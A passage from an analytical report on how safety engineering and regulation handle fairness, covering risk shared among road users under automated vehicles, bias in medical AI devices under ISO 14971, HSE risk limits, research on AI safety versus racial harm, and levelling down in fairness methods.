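| Total | 100 | 60 | 17 |
| Risk to wheelchair users compared with people on foot | 5 times | 16 times | 44 times |

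Both fleets have a positive risk balance. Fleet A transfers risk to wheelchair users, because it injures 50% more of them than human drivers did. It breaks the experts' first rule only if wheelchair users count as a separate category. The experts' examples are broad categories such as pedestrians and cyclists, and injuries among pedestrians as a whole fell by 40%.

Fleet B makes both groups safer but leaves by far the largest relative inequality. Choosing human drivers over Fleet B for that reason would lead to more injuries among wheelchair users. The experts would keep the improvement and adjust the driving further, for instance by slowing down and leaving more space. They don't consider this favouritism, because human drivers' behaviour partly causes the inequality.

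However, they attach three conditions. There must be evidence that the group suffers a high share of harm relative to its time on the road, that the change does not raise another group's harm above its current level, and that the car can detect the group reliably. The last condition is sensible, but it means the people a detector misses most often are the last to benefit from more careful driving.

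Koopman and Widen argue for limiting risk transfer mainly because they predict that the public won't accept such transfers. They cite survey research on how much safer than human drivers automated vehicles should be, but not on how people want the remaining risk divided. They also concede that the limit could reduce the technology's total safety benefit. Their stronger evidence is that official bodies independently reached the same view. Besides the European experts, the Law Commission in Britain recommended in 2022 that automated vehicles should not shift risk onto vulnerable groups.

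These are all recommendations. Koopman (2024) proposes adding the idea to safety terminology by calling a system acceptable only if a safety case shows that it meets every constraint, including one on how risk is distributed. Koopman (2025), in *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, compares the current definition of safety, the absence of unreasonable risk, to describing food as "non-toxic" when people want it to be "edible".

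US vehicle recalls already give higher-risk groups some enforceable protection. The federal road safety agency, NHTSA, can treat a pattern of similar crashes as a safety defect, and Koopman and Widen note that it has not historically considered whether the vehicle was safer overall. A car that repeatedly hit wheelchair users could therefore be recalled even if its overall safety record were excellent. But the agency could detect the pattern only after enough people had been injured, and only if someone had recorded that they used wheelchairs.

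Crash tests can find the problem earlier. Euro NCAP, which publishes star ratings for new cars, tests emergency braking with a child-sized dummy as well as an adult one. In the situations it covers, the separate child test prevents good results with adults from hiding bad ones with children. *From Data to Road Safety Advancing Car-to-Pedestrian AEB Test Scenarios*, by Petersson, Ryrberg and colleagues, describes how Euro NCAP also began to give more weight to robustness in 2026 so that its tests better reflect real traffic.

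Comparing each group's risk with its risk under human drivers also accepts existing inequality in traffic risk. A report for the US Federal Highway Administration found that Black and Indigenous people and people with low incomes were heavily overrepresented among those killed or seriously injured in traffic. An automated fleet that reproduced this pattern exactly would not transfer risk from one group to another.

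It is harder to establish whether automated vehicles add to this. Koopman and Widen report that 11 of the 74 robotaxi incidents recorded by the San Francisco Fire Department occurred around the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district. They find this concerning, but the district also has some of the most frequent emergency call-outs in the country, so the figure may largely reflect how often fire engines and robotaxis meet there.

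### Bias as a source of medical hazards

Medical-device makers manage risk under ISO 14971, whose current edition dates from 2019. Its procedure is close to the general one that safety engineers use, but makers must also show that a device's benefits outweigh its overall residual risk. Their senior managers set the policy for deciding which risks are acceptable.

*Application of BS EN ISO 14971 to machine learning in artificial intelligence* (2023), known as BS/AAMI 34971, explains how to apply ISO 14971 to medical devices that use machine learning. BSI wrote it with AAMI, an American association for medical instrumentation. The guide lists bias and "health inequity", along with cybersecurity and poor data management, among the risks that machine learning creates or increases. It adds no requirements to ISO 14971, so a maker that overlooked bias would be failing to do the hazard analysis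 that the standard already requires.

According to AAMI, the 2022 report on which the guide is based was the first AI guidance that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) formally recognised. BSI still listed the British version as current in June 2026.

That month ISO (2026) published an international successor, the technical specification ISO/TS 24971-2, which BSI has adopted in Britain. The final draft defines bias neutrally, as a "systematic difference in treatment of certain objects, people, or groups". Under this definition, a deliberate adjustment that makes a device work better on dark skin counts as bias, so the maker's task is to control *unwanted* bias. The draft lists unwanted bias among its topics but no longer lists health inequity. The specification doesn't apply to devices that use large language models or other generative AI.

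The new specification has a 15-row table that links hazards, including bias, to harms and possible controls. The testing and certification organisation NSF considers this the most useful part. But NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026) criticises the specification for telling makers which risks to consider but rarely how to measure them. For example, it mentions the size of test samples for the intended patients without explaining how to calculate it. A maker can therefore list bias as a hazard but test too few people to detect it.

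### What medical regulators ask for

In 2013 guidance, the FDA recommended testing a pulse oximeter on at least ten healthy people, including at least two with dark skin, or 15% of the group if that was more. For ordinary finger clips, the root-mean-square error had to be no more than 3 percentage points. An oximeter with an error of 2 points on lighter skin and 2.5 on darker skin would pass, even if it missed far more cases of low oxygen on darker skin.

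In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance that raised the recommended number of people in pulse oximeter studies to at least 150, with a range of skin tones, and asked makers to compare accuracy across those tones. The draft treats fairness as part of the ordinary evidence that a device works. Separate draft guidance that month recommended that makers of AI-enabled devices report performance by subgroup, such as by age, sex, race and ethnicity. FDA guidance is not binding, but a maker that ignores it has to persuade the agency's reviewers some other way.

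The British government commissioned an independent review of equity in medical devices in 2022. The review, chaired by the public health professor Margaret Whitehead, reported in March 2024 on oximeters and similar optical devices, AI-enabled devices, and scores that predict disease from genes. It called for better evidence of accuracy across skin tones before new oximeters reach the market. The government responded that the regulator, the MHRA, was already asking applicants to describe how they would address bias. That request is less demanding than a required test, because an applicant can describe a plan without showing that it works.

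In 2021, the MHRA, the FDA and Health Canada agreed on ten principles for machine learning in medical devices. Under these principles, participants in clinical studies should represent the intended patients, and users should be told how well a device performs for relevant subgroups.

### A missed melanoma in the risk file

Suppose a company makes a tool that analyzes photographs of moles to identify which patients family doctors should refer for suspected melanoma, a skin cancer. Most of the tool's training photographs show light skin.

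The risk file for a skin cancer tool starts with the intended use, which here covers adults of every skin tone. The team then traces how harm could occur. For example, the training data contain few melanomas on dark skin, the tool rates one as harmless, the doctor trusts the result, the patient goes home, and the cancer spreads before anyone finds it. Burr, Arana and colleagues (2024), in *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance of Digital Health and Healthcare*, count encoded bias in a dataset as a hazard. Under a stricter reading of ISO 14971, the wrong result might be the hazard and the bias one of its causes. The choice matters little if the file records the whole chain, because the team can then act on any step.

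Next comes the estimate. Suppose that the tool assesses 100,000 patients a year and that one in five missed melanomas leads to serious harm.

| | Lighter skin | Darker skin |
|---|---|---|
| Patients assessed | 90,000 | 10,000 |
| Melanomas among them | 900 | 20 |
| Melanomas missed | 45 (5%) | 5 (25%) |
| Cases of serious harm | 9 | 1 |
| Serious harm per patient assessed | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

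The tool misses a five times larger share of melanomas on darker skin than on lighter skin, but melanoma is five times rarer in people with darker skin, so the probability of harm per patient assessed is the same for both groups. If the company uses this measure, it will find no difference, even if it gives each group its own row. The difference appears only if the company calculates the risk for patients who have melanoma. Their chance of serious harm from a wrong result is 1% with lighter skin and 5% with darker skin.

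The company then compares the risk with its own criteria. ISO's draft advises setting the acceptance criteria for a device's performance at the start of development. If the company set only a limit on serious harm, say 1 in 5,000 patients, the tool passes for both groups. If it also limited the miss rate to 10% in each group, the tool fails and the company has to reduce the risk.

The team first improves the design by collecting more photographs of melanoma on dark skin and retraining the model. In a new test, the tool misses 2 of 40 such melanomas, or 5%, the same rate as for lighter skin. With so few cases, however, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 15%. As a protective measure, the team makes the tool withhold its result and advise a referral when a photograph differs too much from the training data. Finally, the team states in the instructions the miss rate for each group and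 the number of cases used to calculate it.

The residual risk in the file is now a measured miss rate of 5%, with a wide margin of uncertainty. The company must still weigh the tool's overall residual risk against its benefits, but this step does little to protect the smaller group. The tool finds 855 of the 900 melanomas on lighter skin, so its benefits would probably still appear to outweigh its risks even if it missed all 20 melanomas on darker skin.

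Monitoring after release will take a long time to establish how often the tool misses melanoma on darker skin. At a miss rate of 5%, it would miss about one such melanoma a year, and at 15% about three. Another clinic may find a missed cancer months later without connecting it to the tool or recording the patient's skin tone.

### Disadvantages without an injury

The company could deal with the problem more cheaply by limiting the intended use to patients with lighter skin. It would still have to consider doctors who use the tool on other patients anyway, but most of the risk to the smaller group would no longer appear in the risk management file. However, 10,000 patients a year would lose access to the tool and its benefits. ISO 14971 requires the company to weigh the harm a device may do, but not the benefit lost to people outside its intended use.

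Withholding a result to protect patients can also create inequality. If the tool withholds its result for 30% of patients with darker skin and 5% of the others, a much larger share of the first group will wait for a specialist. The team should record the wait as a risk if it could delay treatment. If patients would only lose a day's pay and make a second journey, the team probably won't record it. The team probably also won't record the experience of a patient who watches a doctor take the same photograph four times because the tool rejects images of their skin.

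Burr and colleagues give another reason why risk files miss such things. Companies may leave the assessment to an expert who treats it as a compliance exercise, without adequately involving the people affected. A patient might mention the repeated photographs in the first interview, but unless the team could describe them as damage to health, it would need to record them somewhere other than the list of hazards.

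Vehicle safety rules have the same gap. UL 4600 defines loss more broadly than ISO 26262, including damage to property and the environment and injury to animals, but it does not list being refused a ride. The European experts limited their safety recommendations to physical harm. They left access to transport out of their report for lack of time, although they considered it at least as important as the subjects they covered. A robotaxi company that stays out of a poor district, or buys no cars that can carry a wheelchair, denies people transport without injuring them as passengers.

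## Should discrimination count as a safety problem?

A robotaxi company's safety team can ignore a poor district that its cars never enter if safety means freedom from injury, but not if it means freedom from every kind of harm. The disagreement is mostly about discrimination that deprives people of a job, a loan or a ride. Discrimination that changes who gets hurt is much less disputed, because injuries count as harm on any definition.

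On the broad view, discrimination is a safety problem because it is harmful. Defenders of the connected view define harm more narrowly but argue that nobody can judge safety properly without considering fairness. On the separate view, discrimination is a different kind of wrong and needs its own standards and specialists.

### Safety as the reduction of any harm

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that a research project counts as AI safety if, and only if, it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development or use of AI. By this definition, work on bias and privacy belongs to the field along with work on bioweapons. They think many safety researchers would accept the definition if asked but don't follow it in practice. Some limit the field to catastrophes from future systems, and others treat it as a branch of safety engineering.

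Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask which concept of AI safety would be best to have, rather than how people use the term now. They want a concept that explains what existing safety research has in common and helps to reduce harm. A definition limited to future catastrophes explains the field poorly, because most technical safety research consists of experiments on present models. It also hides causes that different harms share. For example, language models produce both hate speech and instructions for making bombs because of what was in their training data. A definition limited to engineering would exclude philosophical work on whether AI agents would have reasons to seek power.

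Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare how well the definitions reduce harm by imagining three research communities. One ranks projects purely by how much harm each is likely to prevent. The other two do the same, except that one gives low priority from the start to anything that isn't about future catastrophes, and the other to anything that isn't engineering. Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect the unrestricted community to prevent the most harm. They conclude that AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

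In this comparison, the unrestricted community ranks projects well by assumption, so a community that excludes some projects can hardly do better. A real organisation with a broad remit might rank them badly, for instance because nobody knows how to compare a biased hiring tool with a small chance of a pandemic. Specialists with a narrower remit might then prevent more harm. The argument is a good reason not to let a definition settle priorities in advance, but it doesn't show that merging the teams would lead to better priorities.

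Some prominent researchers worry that attention to discrimination will distract from worse dangers. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who told Rolling Stone in 2023 that digital intelligence replacing humans was "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". The physicist Max Tegmark said the same year that other issues would stop mattering once everybody was extinct. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that a broad field would still put catastrophes first if that prevented the most harm, though they suspect it would not. Hinton and Tegmark are also ranking dangers rather than defining safety, and a less serious danger can still be a safety problem.

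Even the broad view leaves out some fairness work. Harding and Kirk-Giannini exclude research on whether those who use AI hold power legitimately, and research whose main aim is justice for people AI has already harmed. Helping a rejected applicant challenge the decision, for example, may be valuable even if it prevents no future harm.

They are also defining a field of research, whereas an assurance framework needs a testable claim. A funder can support studies of both bias and bioweapons without deciding how much bias makes a model unsafe, but an assessor who signs the statement "this hiring tool is acceptably safe" has to decide that. The broad definition does not help with that decision.

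### Discrimination as a hazard

Habli writes that safety engineers have traditionally dealt with physical harm and have more recently added psychological harm. Habli calls definitions that also include discrimination, misinformation and threats to democracy "expansive", and does not settle whether such harms belong to safety or to responsible AI more broadly. Habli still wants safety engineers to consider these harms systematically, and to include them in safety assurance where they are causally relevant. For example, bias in a triage model would be causally relevant if it delayed treatment.

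Fairness also affects whether a risk is acceptable. Habli regards acceptability as a social judgement, so the people affected, or representatives they trust, should take part in it. They should hear about the physical, psychological and societal risks together and be able to discuss whether the benefits and risks are fairly distributed. For this reason, Habli considers it counterproductive to treat safety in isolation from fairness. Suppose a city agrees that a robotaxi company's remaining risk is acceptable, and the company's fairness team later finds that most of the risk falls on children. The parents never agreed to that, so the company has to reopen the decision.

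In *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*, Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022) say they think discrimination is plausibly always a hazard, in engineering terms. They accept that it is usually wrong because it is unfair rather than because it does harm, and that some discrimination harms nobody. Partly because they see discrimination as a hazard, and partly because they find it more practical, their template for an ethics assurance case puts discriminatory bias under the principle of avoiding unjustified harm. Further questions of fairness come under a principle of justice.

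A team could list discrimination as a hazard without first proving an injury, because a hazard needs only to be a possible cause of harm. An applicant rejected through discrimination may lose income, and a patient whom a clinic treated badly may skip the next appointment.

The next step, estimating the risk, can understate discrimination. Suppose a recruitment site hides a vacancy from 1,000 women because of their sex. All but ten find equally good work in the same week, and those ten lose a month's wages. A hazard analysis would record ten months of lost wages and might class the risk as tolerable. But the site discriminated directly against all 1,000 women, even though most of them lost little. Listing discrimination as a hazard can make a company notice it, but the risk score is the wrong way to decide whether to accept it.

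In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) asked people in the machine-learning industry whether two established safety methods could help with social and ethical risks.

The older method, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), goes through a system part by part. The team lists what each part should do, how it could fail, and what would happen if it did. They then score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and detection, and multiply the three scores to decide what to fix first. Suppose a robotaxi team gives two failures the same detection score of 5. Hitting a pedestrian scores 10 for severity and 1 for likelihood, which gives 50. Refusing pick-ups in a poor district scores 4 for severity and 9 for likelihood, which gives 180. The refused rides rank far above the collision because the team had to rate a death and an injustice on the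 same ten-point scale.

The newer method, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), starts from losses. Analysts ask who has a stake in the system and what those people value, so unequal access to transport can count as a loss, as can an injury. They then map who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback each controller gets, and look for control actions that would cause a loss if taken, not taken, or taken at the wrong time. The robotaxi's dispatch software, for example, might send cars to districts where people have taken many rides. A district with few cars produces few rides, so the software sends it even fewer cars. Every component works as designed, so an analysis that looked only for broken parts could miss the problem.

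STPA is therefore better suited than FMEA to wrongs that don't injure anyone. But it does not estimate likelihood, so the team still needs another way to decide how much inequality to accept.

In the summer of 2022, Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners from six companies who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning. They concluded that the two methods could bring structure to this work, which was disjointed and inconsistent, but would be hard to fit into the industry's fast pace. The interviews recorded first reactions to the methods, not results from using them. In an earlier study, Martelaro and colleagues interviewed eight people and concluded that existing hazard-analysis tools could not readily support machine-learning systems.

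### Arguments for a separate requirement

Porter and colleagues concede that discrimination can be wrong without being harmful, which is also the best starting point for the separate view. Suppose a hiring tool rejects a woman because of her sex, she finds a better job elsewhere, and the company that rejected her collapses a month later. She is better off than if she had been hired, but the company still wronged her. A defender of the broad view could answer that unequal treatment is itself a harm. That would preserve the definition, but if every wrong counts as a harm, "safe" comes to mean roughly "not wrong", and a passenger or a hospital learns nothing in particular from being told that a system is safe.

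Equal treatment also depends on how groups compare with each other. Suppose vehicles with a particular braking system hit wheelchair users three times as often as people on foot, and an update raises the risk for people on foot to the same level. The update removes the inequality without making anyone safer. It would be a step backwards under a safety requirement, but might improve a score that combines safety and fairness.

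Mario Trapp, an engineer at the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, gives a more practical reason in *Why Safety Matters*. He fully supports efforts to certify AI for qualities such as freedom from discrimination, but worries that they will dilute the benchmarks for safety. Performance that AI researchers consider excellent can be many orders of magnitude short of what engineers consider safe. For instance, a detector that is right 99.9% of the time might top a ranking, but it fails once in 1,000 attempts. Improving it by five orders of magnitude, the low end of the gap Trapp has in mind, would mean one failure in 100 million. Fairness tests often measure in whole percentage points. If one certificate for "trustworthy AI" covers both safety and fairness, a buyer may not realise how different the two standards are.

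This is a serious objection to giving safety and fairness a shared score or threshold, but a weaker one to assessing them in one process, because a company can keep a strict limit on collisions and a separate limit on group differences in the same file. Trapp's own benchmark also depends partly on how risk is distributed. Trapp wants self-driving cars to make traffic provably less dangerous for every traffic participant, so a fleet that halved road deaths but hit more wheelchair users than human drivers do would fail the benchmark. Trapp reaches this result from safety principles, without appealing to discrimination law.

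Assessing safety and assessing discrimination require different expertise. Someone who can trace a collision to a faulty sensor is not necessarily qualified to judge whether a hiring rule is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. A single team might also neglect whichever subject it knows less about, as Prégent and Grinbaum's training sessions suggest. That is a good reason to employ both kinds of specialist, but not necessarily a reason to separate their assessments, since neither group can fully understand an unequal collision rate without the other.

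### Limits on the risk to any one person

British policy shows that safety engineers have considered how harm is distributed as well as its total, which weakens the case for treating discrimination as separate from safety. In 1986, after the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, Sir Frank Layfield recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, publish tolerable levels of "individual and social risk". According to HSE's subsequent guidelines, he also wanted public opinion to underlie the evaluation of risk.

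HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, which set out the regulator's general approach in 2001, combines two kinds of rule. The first limits the risk to any individual, and HSE describes it as based on equity because everybody has a right to a certain level of protection. The second compares the cost of a safety measure with the harm it would prevent.

Under HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which applies to sites such as chemical plants, the two rules govern different levels of risk. The limit between them is a 1 in 10,000 risk of death per year for members of the public and 1 in 1,000 for workers. Above it, the operator has to reduce the risk "almost irrespective of cost". Below it, the operator must make the risk as low as reasonably practicable, taking costs into account. If the risk is below about one in a million per year, following established good practice may be enough.

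Suppose 500 people live beside a plant, and each has a 1 in 5,000 chance of dying in an accident there in a given year. Another 100,000 people live further away, each with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. The average risk is about 1 in 500,000, far below the limit for the public. But the 500 neighbours' risk is above it, so the operator has to act, however few people are affected. An average miss rate does not give children or wheelchair users this protection.

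The operator then reduces the neighbours' risk to 1 in 12,500, just inside the limit. Halving it again would cost £1 million a year and prevent 0.02 deaths a year, or £50 million for each death prevented. A cost-benefit analysis would probably reject that. The neighbours would be left with 80 times the risk of everybody else, and the calculation would be the same regardless of whether they were poor, disabled or mostly from one ethnic group. The individual limit guarantees a minimum of protection but not equality.

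HSE also considers what it calls societal concerns, which can justify regulating a hazard even when the risk to each person is low. It gives the example of hard hats, which were made compulsory on construction sites because so many people were exposed. *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* connects these concerns to risks that offend society's "collective sense of equity and fairness", but its examples are major disasters and genetically modified organisms, not discrimination.

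Inequity as such mostly falls outside this system. HSE noted in 2001 that people sometimes raised safety to object to an unfair division of benefits and burdens, for instance when a new airport lowered the value of nearby houses. In such cases, HSE might confine itself to health, safety and welfare and advise leaving the wider dispute to the political system. It did the same with nuclear power, assessing the safeguards and leaving Parliament to weigh the benefits against the risks.

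The framework is still in use. In June 2025, HSE said it was republishing it as web pages and did not intend to change the principles. HSE now also lists the "number and demographics of people at risk" among the factors it considers when deciding how to intervene. British safety regulators have therefore long had a rule about who bears physical risk, which supports the connected view. They have also declined to rule on other kinds of unfairness, which is broadly consistent with the separate view.

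### How researchers draw the line

Silva's study, published in November 2026, measures the overlap between research on AI safety and research on racial harm. It covers 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. A language model sorted the papers by title and abstract into safety, ethics, reliability and general machine learning. A second pass then removed papers that treated safety or ethics only as a side issue.

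Safety papers rose from 34 (0.5% of the total) in 2020 to 1,282 (6.4%) in 2025. Ethics papers stayed between 5% and 7% of the total, and safety papers overtook them in 2025. Of the 2,182 safety papers in that period, 8 mentioned race, 6 of them only in passing, and none named Black or African-diaspora communities. About 11% of safety papers mentioned any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers.

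These figures depend heavily on how Silva defined safety. Silva counted a paper as safety research if it dealt with aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse or loss of control. Silva classified papers on social bias in language models as ethics unless they treated the bias mainly as a frontier safety problem. Silva chose this narrow definition because it resembles the one that leading developers use, and acknowledges that the definition itself creates part of the separation between race research and safety research.

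To get round this, Silva relies on three measures that are meant not to depend on how the model sorted the papers. The first, how often safety papers mention race, does depend on the sorting, because most papers on racial bias fall outside the definition. The vocabulary of the 254 papers that focused on race is more convincing. Only 3 described the racial harm in terms of safety, and the model recorded this separately from the paper's category. Place of publication is also informative. Three ethics conferences published 55% of the race-focused papers but only 2.5% of all the papers in the study.

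The study provides little evidence about the safety of cars and medical devices. Silva put research on making ordinary vision models robust in the reliability category and did not look for race there, so the count could have missed an audit of pedestrian detectors. The study also excludes journals, workshops, preprints and anything that appears only in the body of a paper. Silva checked 131 cases in which two language models disagreed, and the human label matched the study's in 96 of them.

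Silva explains the results using the work of the cultural theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argued that Western thought treats one kind of person, white and bourgeois, as standing for all of humanity. On this reading, safety researchers see a catastrophe only where that kind of person is at risk. Counting abstracts can't show why researchers left race out, though, and the counts also fit a more ordinary explanation. Nearly three-quarters of the safety papers are about interpreting models, attacking them to find weaknesses, or training them to behave as intended, and these tend to describe models rather than people. They seldom deal with the field's best-known catastrophes either. Only 28 of the 2,182 were mainly about biological risk, deceptive models, dangerous capabilities or methods of control.

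The division causes a practical problem. Silva found papers showing that filters for toxic language, and some methods of training models to behave well, disadvantage speakers of African American English. These papers are presented as ethics papers, so the people who build the filters may never read them.

### What developers and governments test for

Leading AI developers publish frontier safety frameworks, which set out what they will do if a model becomes dangerously capable. These frameworks usually cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control. Crossing a threshold in one of these areas triggers stronger safeguards or a pause. According to Silva, most frameworks have no such trigger for discrimination, so a large difference in a model's performance between racial groups would not oblige the company to act under the framework.

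Silva mentions two exceptions. The chipmaker NVIDIA, which also develops models, covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and sends such cases to an independent ethics committee for mandatory review. The Canadian developer Cohere covers harm from ordinary, non-malicious use, including discriminatory outcomes.

One reason frameworks usually omit discrimination is that their thresholds concern capabilities, which tend to grow as models improve, so a company can test for them and wait until a model reaches a threshold. Discrimination is not a capability, and a weak model can discriminate as badly as a strong one. It also depends on how a customer uses the model, for instance to rank job applicants. A threshold for dangerous capability would therefore be a poor way to detect it. A framework can include discrimination by other means, as NVIDIA's does with its committee.

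The *International AI Safety Report*, a government-backed expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has become narrower. In the January 2025 edition, the chapter on malfunctions had sections on both bias and loss of control. The 2026 edition still groups risks broadly into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, but it concentrates on emerging risks from the most capable systems. Its chapter on malfunctions covers reliability and loss of control and has no separate section on bias.

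The British government changed its position more openly. In 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said the new AI Safety Institute would explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks, The Independent reported. In February 2025, Technology Secretary Peter Kyle renamed it the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) told Chi Onwurah, chair of the relevant parliamentary committee, that it would study serious risks with security implications, such as help with chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

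In a written statement, *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) said the new name better reflected priorities the team had always had, and that its work did not centre on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination". That is hard to reconcile with Sunak's description, though a body's daily work can differ from its founding speech. Critics saw a real change. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quoted objectors including Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI.

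A specialised body can narrow its remit without denying that other harms matter. Kyle makes this point in his letter by assigning bias to other government work: the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of ways to reduce discrimination, and the government's programme on AI assurance. A team that tests whether a model can help somebody build a weapon needs chemists and security clearances, and it may do that job better if it has no other.

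The reply works only if somebody else does the remaining work. Where HSE's powers overlap with those of another authority, it often agrees not to enforce its own rules because enforcing the other law will protect the public adequately. Applied to the institute, the same test would be whether another body can find discrimination in advanced models as well as the institute could have. The institute works directly with leading developers and tests their models. Kyle names programmes that fund research and promote good practice, but no other public body with that kind of access. If there is none, the government may learn whether a new model can help with a cyberattack before anyone outside the company has checked it for discrimination.

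## Can making a system fairer make it less safe, or the reverse?

Making a system fairer can make it less safe, and making it safer can make it less fair. A developer can close the gap between two groups by making the system worse for one of them, and training a system to resist attacks can reduce accuracy most where it was already lowest. But developers can avoid many of these conflicts, and some changes make a system both safer and fairer.

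### Levelling down

The pedestrian detector in the earlier example misses 10% of adults and 30% of children. Among 9,500 adults and 500 children, it misses 950 + 150 = 1,100 people. The developer has to close the gap but doesn't know how to make the detector detect more children, so the developer makes it ignore fainter adult shapes until it misses 30% of adults too. The group error gap falls from 20 points to zero, but the detector now misses 2,850 + 150 = 3,000 people. Children are no safer, because it still misses 150 of them.

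Philosophers call this levelling down. A carmaker is unlikely to do it on purpose, but *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) argues that common methods for making models fairer do it without anyone noticing. Its main example is a system that predicts lung cancer and finds a smaller share of future cancers in Black patients than in white patients. A hospital can catch more cancers in Black patients by treating borderline cases as high-risk, but this adds false alarms. A gap may remain even after the borderline cases run out.

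Requiring equal detection rates doesn't determine how high those rates should be, so the software chooses the level that reduces accuracy least. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both groups have the same number of future cancers and the system finds six fewer among Black patients. It could flag 60 more Black patients, each with a 10% chance of cancer. That would find six more cancers and add 54 false alarms, for a net increase of 48 errors. Or it could reclassify ten white patients, each with a 60% chance of cancer, as low-risk. That would miss six more cancers but avoid four false alarms, for a net increase of two errors. Software that maximises accuracy will take the second option, which leaves six more white patients undiagnosed and helps no Black patients.

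Mittelstadt and colleagues ran example code from two popular toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. In both, the gap between groups narrowed partly because the better-off group's results got worse. Developers usually report only overall accuracy and the size of the gap, so a reader can't tell who gained and who lost. Mittelstadt and colleagues object to using these measures to choose a model, but not to using them to find a problem, as the fictional supplier in Borg and colleagues' study planned to do with the IBM toolkit.

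The same weakness affects at least one system in use. Under a US legal settlement, Meta adjusts who sees certain adverts, such as those for housing and jobs, to reduce differences between groups. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that the adjustment reduced the differences measured under the settlement but also raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw the adverts. The settlement doesn't require Meta to maintain the total number of views, so Meta can comply even if everybody's access shrinks.

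Levelling down has defenders, at least in special cases. A strict egalitarian, who values equality for its own sake, would see some good in it. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept it where a group holds an unfair advantage in something scarce, such as a college's sports budget, or where it serves as temporary pressure for change. In 2004, for instance, a county in Oregon stopped issuing all marriage licences until the courts had decided whether same-sex couples could marry. But they also cite Jackson, Mississippi, which closed its public swimming pools rather than integrate them, leaving Black residents formally equal but still without a public pool.

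These defences rarely apply to physical safety. Detecting one patient's cancer doesn't normally prevent a doctor from detecting another's, so detecting fewer cancers in white patients doesn't help Black patients. In the pedestrian example, achieving equality means missing 1,900 more adults.

### A minimum for every group

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rates instead. If $r_g$ is the share of cancers that the system finds in group $g$, the requirement is

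$$r_g \ge r_{\min} \quad \text{for every group } g$$

Making one group worse off can't help a developer meet this requirement. For example, the pedestrian detector might be allowed to miss at most 15% of any group. The miss rate for adults is already within that limit, so the developer only has to halve the rate for children, which reduces the total number of people missed from 1,100 to 1,025.

*What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) points out that a rule requiring *equal shares* of each group to reach a minimum can still lead to levelling down, because a developer can satisfy it by pushing people in every group below the minimum.

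Developers can apply minimum rates with existing software. *OxonFair* (2024) presents a toolkit that can require a model to find at least 70% of positive cases in every group, and demonstrates this on images of skin conditions. The toolkit also has a setting that rules out levelling down when a developer enforces equality.

Minimum rates also have drawbacks. Mittelstadt and colleagues acknowledge that, for the same degree of equality, their method usually loses more accuracy than the standard ones. In cancer screening, most of that loss consists of false alarms. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) considers the extreme case of flagging everybody and argues that unnecessary tests are alarming at best and can kill if the follow-up is invasive. And if a hospital can do only 100 scans a week, extra scans for one group do leave fewer for others.

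The method also requires the system to know which group a person belongs to, because each group has its own threshold. A hospital may have that information on file, but a car can't apply a special threshold to a child it hasn't yet detected. It would have to lower the threshold for every faint shape, and would then brake more often for shadows. A hospital is more likely to face a legal difficulty. If it uses separate thresholds for ethnic groups, two patients with the same score get different treatment because of their ethnicity, which a British court might regard as direct discrimination.

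Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Software Fairness Dilemma*, tried a similar one-sided approach on tabular data, such as records of income, credit and healthcare needs. They first tested eight bias-reduction methods on 44 tasks. The disadvantaged group usually gained, but the advantaged group usually lost. They then applied the best method only to the disadvantaged group. That group kept its gains, the other group lost nothing, and overall accuracy was about the same as when they applied the method to everyone. The share of people who received a favourable decision rose by only about one percentage point. They call this result preliminary, and it doesn't remove the legal question.

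### A smaller gap with worse results for everybody

Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) found in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* that many fairness methods made image classifiers less accurate for every group, including the one they were supposed to help. The gap between groups shrank only because the better-off group lost more accuracy.

Their explanation is that large image models can memorise their training images. A model that gets every training image right has no gap in errors between groups on those images, so penalising unequal errors there has no effect. The gap appears only on new images. Any method that disrupts training can still reduce that gap by making the model worse overall, since a model that guesses at random is equally inaccurate for every group.

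More recent work broadly agrees. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, compared fairness methods on seven image datasets, including some of faces and skin lesions. Many earlier studies had compared new methods with a carelessly trained ordinary model. Tan, Hu and Zhang first tuned the ordinary model thoroughly, then checked whether each method left any group worse off.

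A method that directly penalises the gap between groups made both groups worse off on five of the seven datasets. When the task was to recognise wavy hair in photographs of celebrities, the method narrowed the accuracy gap between women and men from 6.8 points to 5.9, but accuracy fell from 83.8% to 83.2% in the worse-off group and from about 90.5% to 89.1% in the other.

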